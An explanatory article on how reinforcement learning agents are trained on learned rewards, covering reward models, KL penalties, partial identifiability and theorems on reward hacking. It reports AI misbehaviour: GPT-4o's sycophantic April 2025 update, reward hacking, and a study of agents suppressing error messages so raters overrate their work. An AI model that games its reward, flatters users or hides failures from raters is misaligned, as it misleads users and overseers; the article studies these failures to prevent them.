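# Why reinforcement learning agents trained on learned rewards diverge from their designers' intent, and what robustness means for them

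## How a reward is learned and how an agent is trained on it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and changes to score higher. A programmer can write the reward for a board game in one line, such as a point for a win. Nobody has such a line for "a helpful answer" or "a well-scrambled egg", so developers fit the reward to judgements instead. People, or other AI systems, look at samples of the agent's behaviour and pick the better ones, and a second program learns to predict their picks. The agent then trains on this second program's output, the learned reward. The designers would like to maximise the true reward, a function that scores outcomes as they would on full reflection. They never observe it directly, and an agent can do well on the learned reward while doing something they did not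 want.

OpenAI's language models did this in a harmless way between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, and later models mentioned these creatures even more often. The company found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics as well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit, which nobody at the company had asked for, to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI had applied the reward only under that personality, yet during training the creature words rose by nearly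 the same proportion in samples generated without it.

### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the situation at a given moment, here a room temperature such as 65°F. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 for each step at which the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it is what training adjusts. It assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. After each action, the room warms or cools, which produces the next state, and the agent chooses again.

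At first the thermostat switches its heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, training makes the actions that led to reward more probable, until the policy settles on a rule that nobody programmed, something like "on below 70, off otherwise".

Since an action now can affect rewards much later, training aims at the total over time, which is called the return:

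G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The same policy will earn different returns on different runs, because its choices and the world's responses are both partly random. Its expected return is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. A thermostat that earns 50 points on half its days and 40 on the other half has an expected return of 45. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

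The setup is simpler for a chat model. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the entire response, and one reward arrives at the end, usually with no discounting, so the return is the score of that response. Agents that work through many steps with tools still need the longer form of the return. Unlike the thermostat, which began with a random policy, a language model has already learned to write from enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. That earlier version of the model is the reference policy, written π₀ below.

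### From comparisons to a reward model

The pipeline in use today goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Earlier work had trained agents on human ratings and rankings, mostly in much simpler settings. The paper extended the idea to large neural networks, simulated robots and Atari games. Its system ran three processes in parallel: the policy acted and trained on the current learned reward, people compared clips of its behaviour, and the reward model (the network that computes the learned reward) was refitted to all the comparisons so far.

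"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the real score across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on Atari, where agents trained with 5,500 comparisons per game learned substantially on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

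The first step is to collect comparisons. In the 2017 experiments, a person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and marked one as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The system dropped pairs that were marked impossible to compare. The experiments used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. For a language model, the labeller compares two or more responses to the same prompt. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe Lambert treats as canonical, used about 33,000 prompts for this step, and its labellers ranked four to nine responses to each, so one ranking contained up to 36 pairs.

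Next, developers fit a reward model to the verdicts. The usual bridge from scores to verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a general account of paired comparisons. It gives every response a score r and predicts how often a judge will prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If one response scores 1 point higher than another, it has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. A learned reward therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 4.2 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

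Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices that people actually made. For each pair the training procedure computes a loss, a number to be made small:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
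| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the training loss, while a confident mistake adds a lot. The pairs that the model ranks most wrongly therefore influence training the most, and some of those will be pairs that the labeller got wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, no predicted probability can exceed 95%, however large the difference in score, and a single labelling mistake distorts the fit less.

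For language models, the reward model is normally another language model with a small extra layer that converts its representation of the prompt and response into a single number. Developers mostly train it on each comparison only once, because repeated passes make it memorise the labelled pairs.

### Optimising against the score

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters don't change, so all the improvement comes from selection. With n = 16 and no ties, the selected response scores on average at about the 94th percentile of the reference policy's responses. A larger n raises that percentile, which makes n a convenient way to control the strength of optimisation. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation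 on each query, often use related techniques.

To make the improvement permanent, developers change the policy itself. In each round the model generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that responses scoring above average become more probable and the rest less so. Many thousands of small shifts add up to a new policy. Left alone, this process would go wherever the score led, so most implementations charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The quantity that they maximise is

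expected learned reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Each response from the new policy π has some probability under π and another under π₀, and the divergence is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, measured in nats. If the reference policy chose between two answers evenly and the trained policy picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Best-of-n can make no response more than n times as likely as before, so its divergence never exceeds ln n, which is 2.8 nats for n = 16. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger divergence.

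The coefficient β sets the price of each nat, and the best policy at a given price has an exact form. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of ln(π/π₀) − r/β. Up to a constant, that average is itself a KL divergence, between π and the distribution

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, and Z(x) a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π* is the optimum. It is the reference policy with every response reweighted according to its score.

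Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their learned rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the higher-scored response 73% of the probability. At β = 0.5 it gives it 88%, and at β = 0.1 the other response is drawn only about once in 22,000 times. With a small β, the policy therefore almost always chooses the higher-scored response, even if the modest difference in score was a fitting error. The penalty limits how far the policy moves whether or not the learned reward is right, because it contains no information about the true reward.

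### Fresh comparisons, or stopping

As the policy changes, it produces behaviour that no labeller has seen, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept sending new clips to their labellers throughout training, at a falling rate. When they instead fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training, it sometimes captured only part of the objective of the table-tennis game Pong. The agent then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played rallies that repeated the same sequence endlessly.

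Developers of language models tend to work in rounds. In each round, they gather comparisons of the current model's responses, refit the reward model, and train the language model on it. Meta documented five such rounds for Llama 2 in 2023, and Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as going through many. No formula determines when to stop, and the learned reward is a poor guide because training is designed to raise it. Teams therefore watch other measurements, such as separate test sets and fresh human ratings.

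### AI judges, rubrics and automatic checkers

The verdicts can also come from a language model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a language model reads two responses and a principle from a written list, then picks the response that better fits the principle. These picks train a reward model the same way human picks would.

A more direct arrangement replaces the separate reward model with an AI judge, a language model prompted to grade each response. The judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria for that prompt. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Some items are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts, and others are looser principles, such as using informative and engaging language. In another recipe, a language model writes 7 to 20 rubric items for each science question, with weights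 of 1 to 5 for merits and −1 or −2 for common mistakes.

Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its low price. Lambert puts a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI judgement at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Bias is the worse problem for an agent trained on the result, because random errors tend to cancel as comparisons accumulate, while a consistent bias remains however much data is collected, and training will push the agent towards whatever that bias favours.

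Automatic checkers remove judgement from the scoring. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a short program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77 and 0 if not. For code, the checker runs the program against a set of tests. A checker's score is not a learned reward, because it isn't fitted to data, but it has the same role in the training objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats human feedback, AI feedback and checkers as one scheme because in each case an evaluator's score stands in for a true reward that nobody can compute.

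Wang and colleagues differ from Lambert on how far checkers can be trusted. Lambert writes that models in these domains are robust to overoptimisation, meaning the pursuit of a score past the point where the true reward starts to fall. Wang and colleagues reply in effect that a checker tests only the final answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns as much reward as a sound derivation. This matters little if the designers wanted only the number 77, but if they also care about the reasoning, the checker leaves it unscored.

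We can estimate only roughly how common each source of reward is in 2026, because the developers of the leading models do not publish their full training methods. Lambert calls AI feedback a default method in the published literature. Large companies still use human comparisons and often regard them as a competitive advantage. Lambert expects growing projects to start with AI feedback and add human data later. Checkers supply the reward for much of the training on mathematics and code, and reinforcement learning as a whole uses a growing share of the computing budget.

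Most large models combine these sources, so many different rewards shape their behaviour. The last training stage of DeepSeek's R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, used checkers for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models for different domains, then merge their skills into one model. DeepSeek V4 used more than ten such specialists.

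### Where behaviour can part from intent

The pipeline has three gaps in it, and they need different remedies.

One gap lies between the designers' intent and the learned reward. It arises because labellers make mistakes, written criteria leave things out, and the reward model fits the verdicts imperfectly. Wang and colleagues define the gap for a given prompt and response as the true reward minus the learned one. Their companion test is whether the learned reward ranks responses in the same order as the true reward would. This test is more useful than the difference because a learned reward has no natural zero.

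Another gap opens between the learned reward and the behaviour that optimisation produces, and it can be wide even when the learned reward is nearly right. A reward model may match its designers' judgments on almost everything the reference policy writes and still score a few rare responses too highly. Optimisation favours high-scoring responses, including these, and the stronger it is, the more these errors affect the agent's behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when the resulting behaviour scores high on the learned reward but is poor by the true one.

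The remaining gap is between training and deployment, and a correct reward does not close it. The reward scores only what the agent does in training. Afterwards, the agent follows the policy it learned in situations that may be new, a change known as distribution shift. A thermostat trained only in January, in a house where leaving the heater on all day happens to hold the room at 70°F, would earn full reward for never turning the heater off, and it would still be heating in July. More capable agents can fail more purposefully, by competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Wang and colleagues list this among the close relatives of reward hacking, but it is better to distinguish the two, because a designer can fix reward hacking by correcting the reward, and the thermostat's reward was already correct.

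## What human feedback leaves undetermined about the reward

A learned reward can differ from the true one because its developers collected too few comparisons, and collecting more will reduce that error. No amount of data will fix two other problems. Several rewards may fit every comparison that people could ever make, so the data can't identify the right one. The formula that links rewards to choices, such as the Bradley-Terry model, may also misdescribe how people choose, in which case more data only makes the developers more confident in a wrong reward.

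### Rewards that the same data cannot separate

Statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable if unlimited data would narrow down its value but not determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far this applies to rewards. They treated each kind of feedback as a function that turns a reward into data, and asked which changes to the reward leave the data unchanged. They assumed unlimited data and people who choose exactly as the choice model predicts, so their results describe the best case.

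The reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. The simplest change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another is to alter the reward for a transition that can't happen. A third, redistribution, changes the reward for each state an action might lead to but keeps the action's average reward the same. For example, an action that gave a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability might now give 4 or 6.

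Potential shaping moves reward around in time. It gives each state a number Φ and changes the reward to

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so the agent gains γΦ on entering a state and pays Φ on leaving it. Suppose a delivery robot can go straight to a customer or cut through a park, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Setting Φ to 100 for the park and 0 elsewhere adds 90 for entering the park and subtracts 100 for leaving. The charge comes one step later, so it counts for only 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the return of the park route doesn't change.

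| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state; rewards for transitions the agent can never reach |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | Scaling; rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments, other changes that keep single-step rewards in the same order |
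| A noisy expert's choices in every state | Potential shaping; redistribution |
| A perfect expert's choices in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

"Noisy" here means that people err more often when the options are close in value, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. These errors make their choices more informative than a perfect judge's, because the percentage of verdicts that favour a clip shows how far its return exceeds the other's. A perfect judge would always pick the better clip, so we couldn't tell how large the gap was. Skalse and colleagues warn that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on seeing each pair often enough to know the percentages.

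Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Scaling, shaping and redistribution all leave the optimal policies unchanged as long as the environment and the discount factor don't change, so a developer who wants only an optimal policy can use any reward that fits the data. Most of the data sources Skalse and colleagues studied are good enough for that purpose, though noiseless comparisons are a notable exception.

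*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that Bradley-Terry scores, which have no natural zero, are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If the labellers for a chatbot's reward model compare poems only with poems and proofs only with proofs, their data doesn't determine whether a good poem should outscore a good proof. This ambiguity is harmless when choosing between two poems written for the same prompt, because adding a constant to the score of every response to that prompt doesn't change the optimal policy π*. It does matter to a team that discards all responses below a fixed score, because the data doesn't determine where that threshold falls for each type of prompt. The scale of the scores also matters once training includes a KL penalty, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β.

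### Two rewards that part when the dynamics change

Designers may learn a reward in a simulator and later use it to train a robot in a real building, where the same actions lead to different results. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how badly this transfer can fail when the reward comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, usually an expert's.

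Their example is a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that steers right lands one cell to the right, or diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work in the same way, and the grid wraps around at its edges. The following numbers give two rewards of the kind they describe:

| Where the agent lands | Reward R₁ | Reward R₂ |
|---|---|---|
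| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, steering right earns an average of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under R₁ and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under R₂. Steering left earns −1 under both, and steering up or down earns 0. An expert would therefore steer right whichever reward was the true one. If the floor were dry, so that the agent always landed where it steered, the best action would still be right under R₁ but would be left under R₂.

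Skalse and Abate's transfer lemma generalises the example. Take any reward R₁, any two sets of dynamics τ₁ and τ₂, and any table of numbers r(s, a). Then some reward R₂ satisfies both of these conditions:

average of R₂(s, a, s′) under τ₁ = average of R₁(s, a, s′) under τ₁, for every s and a

average of R₂(s, a, s′) under τ₂ = r(s, a), wherever τ₁ and τ₂ differ

In the proof, the unknowns for a given state and action are R₂'s values at the possible next states, which must satisfy two linear equations. Two different probability distributions can't be multiples of each other, because each sums to one, so the equations always have a solution. If the data cannot reveal redistribution, a learned reward that fits perfectly in training may take any value in deployment wherever the dynamics differ.

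The lemma holds however small the difference in dynamics is, but it describes a worst case that can be far-fetched. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, with probabilities of 50% and 50% in training and 51% and 49% in deployment. For R₂ to average +1 in training and −1 in deployment, it must assign −99 to the first state and +101 to the second. A learning method that favours modest rewards would be unlikely to choose these values. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if the true reward is probably simple and the method looks for simple rewards, the learned reward can be close to the true one with high probability, provided that the data distinguish between the simple candidates. The lemma also requires a reward that depends on which state the agent reaches. If the reward may depend only on the current state and the action, it is the same for every outcome of that action, so there is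 nothing to redistribute between outcomes.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the delivery robot still gains 90 for entering the park, but the later penalty now counts for 99. The shaping, which previously made no difference, now lowers the park route's return by 9 points, and a larger Φ would lower it more.

Comparisons of clips give more information about the reward here than demonstrations do. A rater who watched clips from the slippery floor would see both straight and diagonal moves, and an unlimited number of noisy judgments would be enough to distinguish R₁ from R₂. But those judgments would give no information about transitions that were impossible in training. If the simulated building had no stairs, the learned reward for falling down stairs depends entirely on how the reward model extrapolates.

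### Where the standard model of preference fails

Researchers usually assume that people comparing clips of an agent's behaviour favour the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove that under this assumption even unlimited preferences can fail to determine the optimal policy, and they identify three cases where this happens.

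The first involves chance and perfectly consistent raters. A safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is optimal because its expected reward is 0.5. If the higher reward were 9 instead of 11, the expected reward would be −0.5 and the safe action would be optimal. In both cases, the raters rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so their rankings can't show which action the agent should take.

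Tasks that can end early cause a different problem, which noisy preferences do not solve. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward raises the total of any ten-step clip by 20, so comparisons between ten-step clips stay the same. But the agent now gains a point for each step and does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in their grid-world experiments, where the standard model performed catastrophically without a workaround. The noisy clip comparisons of Skalse and colleagues avoid it because their raters also compare clips of different lengths, including an empty clip, whose return is 0 under any reward.

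In the remaining case, each clip contains a single step. Such clips hold no later reward, so preferences between them are the same for every discount factor. Yet what the agent should do may depend on the discount factor. If γ = 0.9, the agent should choose a reward of 10 now over 12 two steps later, because the later reward is worth only 12 × 0.81 = 9.72. If γ = 0.95, the later reward is worth 10.83, so the agent should wait. Step-by-step ratings therefore can't determine how much an agent with a long task should discount later rewards.

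Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge regret, meaning how much expected reward the actions in a clip gave up compared with the best available ones. One clip might show a car speeding towards a wall and end just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping an imminent crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second. When paid volunteers judged clips from a simple delivery game, regret predicted their choices better than the sum of rewards did and led to better policies. The researchers also prove that unlimited preferences based on regret determine the optimal policies, even if the raters never err.

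The regret model assumes that people recognise the best action when they see it, which is least likely in the tasks where they most need the agent's help. It also reintroduces the slippery-floor problem, because regret depends on an action's average result and not on where the agent happened to land. Raters who judge this way would therefore give identical verdicts under R₁ and R₂.

### Raters who see too little

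Raters can also choose as the model assumes and still be wrong about what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who see only a log of an agent's work. The agent has to install software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

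Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it 0, a failure with a visible error −5 and a hidden failure −6, and the installation works half the time. Under the true reward, installing openly is worth 0.5 on average, and installing with errors suppressed is worth 0. A trusting rater who reads a silent log as a hidden failure only 10% of the time, and otherwise as a skipped installation, gives silent logs an average value of −0.6. Under the learned reward, suppression is then worth 2.7 on average and open installation 0.5. The agent earns more by suppressing errors unless the rater reads at least five in six silent logs as hidden failures.

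Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for an agent that earns more learned reward by increasing the rater's overestimate of its work. The opposite failure, "overjustification", happens when raters are too suspicious. The agent then spends effort on looking good, for example by printing long logs that nobody wants, so that the rater won't mistake a silent success for a skipped task. Suppose that what a rater can see depends only on what happened, and that the policy that looks best is not among the truly best ones. Lang and colleagues prove that this policy must then show at least one of the two failures when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

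Lang and colleagues tested whether modelling the rater's beliefs would fix this, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training found the best policy in none of the four test settings. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The feedback determines only the average value of those two outcomes, so a reward that greatly overvalues suppression can still fit it perfectly.

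### Raters who overlook things or disagree

Sometimes the evidence is in plain view and people miss it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is well hidden. A fluent answer with a subtle, serious error may split raters evenly against a correct one, and the Bradley-Terry model would then score the two as equals. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) are

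log-odds = default + attention × difference in true reward

where the default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format, and attention varies from one comparison to another.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters judge each pair correctly. Suppose A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time each, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's flaw is obvious. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A because B's many wins over C raise its score above A's.

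More labels would not correct this ranking. Xing proves that for any reward, some pattern of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly, so we can't tell from the choices alone which part of them reflects the reward. Public votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, depart from the standard model because they contain cycles, larger than chance would produce, that no single set of scores can fit. Uneven attention would explain these cycles, but so would other causes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to people judging different comparisons by different qualities.

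When raters disagree, pairwise comparisons can also fail to show how preferences are distributed among them. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if the population were spread evenly over all six possible orders. Yet B is the favourite of a third of the evenly spread population and of nobody in the first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot in general recover the mix of preferences, and that developers need rankings of three or more responses to do so.

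Feedback determines the reward even less when developers must also learn which raters to trust. A reward and its exact reverse can then fit the feedback equally well, because the reverse only requires assuming that honest raters are contrary. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) resolves the tie by starting with equal trust in every rater, which points the learned reward the right way if most raters are reliable.

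### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT showed what can happen when users' approval is treated as a measure of quality. The update, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

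OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment. Its account includes no experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

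Before launch, standard evaluations of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so this one probably shared the new reward signal's bias.

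By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was sycophantic. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics are good. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and included a promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a shortage of ratings is unlikely to have been the cause.

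### A different remedy for each error

If there is too little data, developers should collect more, although careful labels can help more than numerous ones. Xing shows that when attention is low, the number of labels needed to tell which of two responses is better grows with 1/(attention² × difference²), so halving raters' attention quadruples the number of labels needed. How much extra comparisons improve policies depends on how hard developers then optimise.

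Reducing this ambiguity requires different kinds of data. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces it whenever each can provide information that the other can't. Within one environment, most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities, so they suggest gathering data from several environments. In the grid example, a single demonstration of the best action on a dry floor would distinguish R₁ from R₂. Comparing clips of different lengths settles whether each step should add or subtract a point, and letting raters inspect the agent's commands as well as its logs would distinguish an installation without errors from one whose errors were suppressed.

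When a model of the raters is wrong, developers can either improve the model or change how they collect judgements. Giving people more time, or tools that point out hidden flaws, brings their choices closer to what the model assumes. Developers can also record other data alongside the choices. Xing's second case study, on a perceptual task, uses response times and eye movements to learn what the choices alone don't show.

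How accurate the model has to be depends on its form and on what the developers want from it. For demonstrations, Skalse and Abate find that a model of a noisy expert can get the amount of noise wrong and still rank all policies correctly, but it tolerates no other mistake. If the developers need only the optimal policies, the expert just has to take the best actions more often than other actions. A model that assumes a perfect expert tolerates no mistakes. For raters with partial information, however, Lang and colleagues find that small errors in modeling the raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward, provided the feedback leaves no ambiguity.

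However, developers cannot expect to learn the model of the raters from the same choices they use to learn the reward. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning both from the same behaviour always allows degenerate solutions, even if the method prefers simple explanations. Developers need other evidence about how people judge, such as tests whose right answers they already know.

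## When a higher learned reward means a lower true one

A learned reward can rank every outcome correctly and still favour the worse of two policies. Suppose a delivery robot's trip can end in three ways:

| Outcome | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: the parcel arrives today | 3 | 3 |
| B: the parcel arrives tomorrow | 2 | 1 |
| C: the robot loses the parcel | 0 | 0 |

The two rewards rank the outcomes in the same order, and the only error is that the learned reward is too low for a parcel that arrives a day late. Suppose the robot can choose between a safe road, which always gets the parcel there tomorrow, and a shortcut, which gets it there today half the time and loses it the other half. The shortcut has an expected learned reward of 1.5 and the safe road has 1, so training favours the shortcut. The shortcut's expected true reward is also 1.5, but the safe road's is 2.

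If the shortcut works with probability p, it is worth 3p under either reward. It is the better choice under the learned reward when p exceeds 1/3, but under the true reward only when p exceeds 2/3. When p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot raises its learned reward and lowers its true reward by taking the shortcut. Only a learned reward of exactly 2 for B would close this gap entirely. The error would do no harm at the optimum if a third road always delivered the parcel today, because the robot would then take that road under either reward.

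### Hackable and unhackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any learned reward is immune to this problem. They call two rewards hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the set contains no such policies, the rewards are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so one reward may be indifferent between policies that the other ranks. The definition assumes nothing about the path that training takes, because researchers cannot predict that path well for large neural networks. It asks only whether some improvement by one reward is a deterioration by the other.

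Some pairs of rewards pass this test for uninteresting reasons. A reward is trivial on a set of policies if they all earn the same expected return. Such a reward can't contradict another, but an agent can't learn from it either. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies the same way. Within a fixed environment, scaling, potential shaping and redistribution all give equivalent rewards.

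By the theorem, if a pair of nontrivial rewards is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, the two rewards are equivalent. This holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions. (According to the paper's abstract, one of the rewards must be constant, which leaves out the equivalent case.) A useful learned reward is therefore unhackable only if it orders every possible policy exactly as the true reward does.

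### Why averaging makes the problem general

The robot example can be extended to prove that two non-trivial, unhackable rewards must be equivalent if agents can toss a coin at the start and then stick to one policy or another. Under any reward, the value of such a mix is the average of its policies' values, weighted by their probabilities. Unhackable rewards must share a best policy and a worst policy, and under each reward, every other policy has the same value as some mix of those two. For B, that mix contains A with probability 2/3 under the true reward and 1/3 under the learned one. The fifty-fifty shortcut is halfway between these mixes, so it is better than B under one reward and worse under the other. The same problem arises for any policy whose two probabilities differ. Unhackable rewards must therefore give the same probability for every policy, which makes them equivalent.

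Most agents don't toss one coin at the start. They draw a fresh action at every step, and averaging their action probabilities does not average their returns. In a corridor, an agent that picks left or right once will walk to one end, while an agent that picks again at each step will dither in the middle. Skalse and colleagues handle this case with visit counts. The count F(s, a) is the number of times a policy is expected to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and the expected return is a weighted sum of these counts:

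J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

We can treat a policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. A reward is an arrow in that space, and the return rises at a constant rate along it. Only the part of the arrow that lies in directions in which the counts can change matters. If the learned and true arrows point in different directions, some step raises the learned return and lowers the true one. When both arrows have length 1, one such step is the learned arrow minus the true arrow. It raises the learned return by 1 − cos θ and lowers the true return by the same amount, where θ is the angle between the arrows.

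Such a step is available whenever the set of policies has some volume, meaning that it contains a policy together with all sufficiently small changes to that policy's action probabilities. Even quite restricted sets have volume, so the theorem still applies when developers consider only well-trained agents, whose learned return is within a fixed margin of the highest, however small that margin. It also applies when they consider only nearly deterministic agents, which take one particular action in each state at least 99% of the time.

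The theorem doesn't strictly apply to neural networks such as language models. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so adjusting them can't produce every small change to its policy. The local argument still holds, because unless the two returns rise fastest in exactly the same direction, some small adjustment of the parameters raises one and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a similar argument about gradients to extend the theory from wrong rewards to wrong models of the environment.

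### What changes for a finite set of policies

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which makes eight policies. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A learned reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because it never scores a worse combination above a better one. A learned reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two has twice the true reward.

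A learned reward that ignores differences between the rooms can also be safe or unsafe. A learned reward of 1 for each room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same learned reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more learned reward than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 rather than 1) but less true reward (2.5 rather than 3).

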